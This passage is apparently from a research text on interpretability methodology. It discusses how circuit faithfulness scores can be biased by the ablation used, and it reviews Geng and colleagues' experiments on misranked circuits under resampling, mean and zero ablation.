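Automated searches usually choose a circuit by how well it performs under one intervention, and researchers often report its score under the same intervention. This is circular, because the search may have chosen a circuit that happens to work well with that intervention's replacement values.

The effect can be large even if nobody does anything wrong. Suppose 1,000 candidate circuits are equally good, but each score includes an error that depends on how the circuit interacts with the replacement values. If these errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best-scoring candidate will appear about 6.5 points better than it is. Testing it on new prompts with the same kind of replacement won't remove an error that comes from the replacement. The candidate's expected advantage disappears under a second intervention whose errors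 are unrelated to those of the first.

A good score under a second, different intervention is stronger evidence of faithfulness than another good score under the first. Bian and colleagues had this advantage because they selected circuits with noise and scored them by patching. A poor score under the second intervention is harder to interpret. The circuit may have relied on the first intervention's replacement values, or the second intervention may require the circuit to do more, as zero ablation does by removing information about token positions. A poor score is easier to interpret if the second intervention preserves the same information as the first. If the first used values resampled from a set of prompts, the second could use averages over those prompts.

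Geng and colleagues measured how often the worse of two circuits gets the better faithfulness score. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, using four tasks with published circuits and the ten InterpBench models. The faithfulness score was the KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. To judge which circuit was really better, they resampled everything outside each circuit from three different prompts in turn, and counted how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, they counted any later year as correct instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on this second measure.

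Running four search methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned edge mask) 30 times per task produced 1,680 circuits. The table gives the results for pairs of circuits from the same method. The loss is how many percentage points worse the favoured circuit was in the misranked pairs.

| Replacement used for the faithfulness score | Published tasks: misranked | Average loss | InterpBench: misranked | Average loss |
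|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled values | 18.0% | 1.39 | 8.7% | 0.20 |
| Mean | 27.6% | 2.28 | 12.0% | 0.74 |
| Zero | 41.2% | 5.55 | 28.9% | 2.27 |

Changing the score did not eliminate the misranking. With resampled values on the published tasks, scoring by logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs, and scoring by probability difference misranked 17.6%.

The comparison between replacements is itself partly circular. Resampling determines which circuit counts as better, so faithfulness scores based on resampling should agree with it most often. The higher rates for means and zeros show that these interventions disagree with resampling, but not that resampling is right.

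Many of the errors under resampling are also small. On the published tasks, the median loss was 0.67 percentage points. With 100 prompts and three sets of replacement values, that is two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of at least 5 points. Some pairs may be misranked because the two circuits are nearly equal, or because KL divergence uses probabilities while the second measure counts only the top answer.

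An experiment without any search gives stronger evidence against zero ablation. Geng and colleagues took the reference circuits and replaced anywhere from one edge to 75% of the edges, keeping each circuit the same size. On one InterpBench task, the edited circuit scored better than the known one under zero ablation in 71.7% of comparisons, and in those cases it matched 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers on average. The edited circuit scored better in only 1.1% of comparisons with resampled values and in none with means. The benchmark specifies the correct circuit, so the evidence that these rankings are wrong doesn't come only from resampling. However, the results varied widely between tasks. On IOI, the edited circuit scored better than the published one in 33.9% of comparisons with means and only 3.9% with zeros.

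Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the altered inputs that the circuit's components receive during the test. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least half a percentage point and the error also appeared on the second set of prompts. They restored some of the replaced signals to their normal values, without changing the circuits. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one such restoration made the score favour the better circuit on both sets of prompts. In 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

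This shows that the ranking can depend on a small part of the surrounding network, but the figure of 96 overstates the case. Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 restorations for each pair and did not compare them with random changes of the same size. If each change had a 10% chance of reversing a ranking, at least one of 50 independent changes would reverse it 99.5% of the time. Checking each success on new prompts rules out reversals that depend on particular prompts, but not reversals that almost any change to the signals would cause. Applying the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs would show whether restoring normal signals mainly corrects errors or just reverses close rankings.
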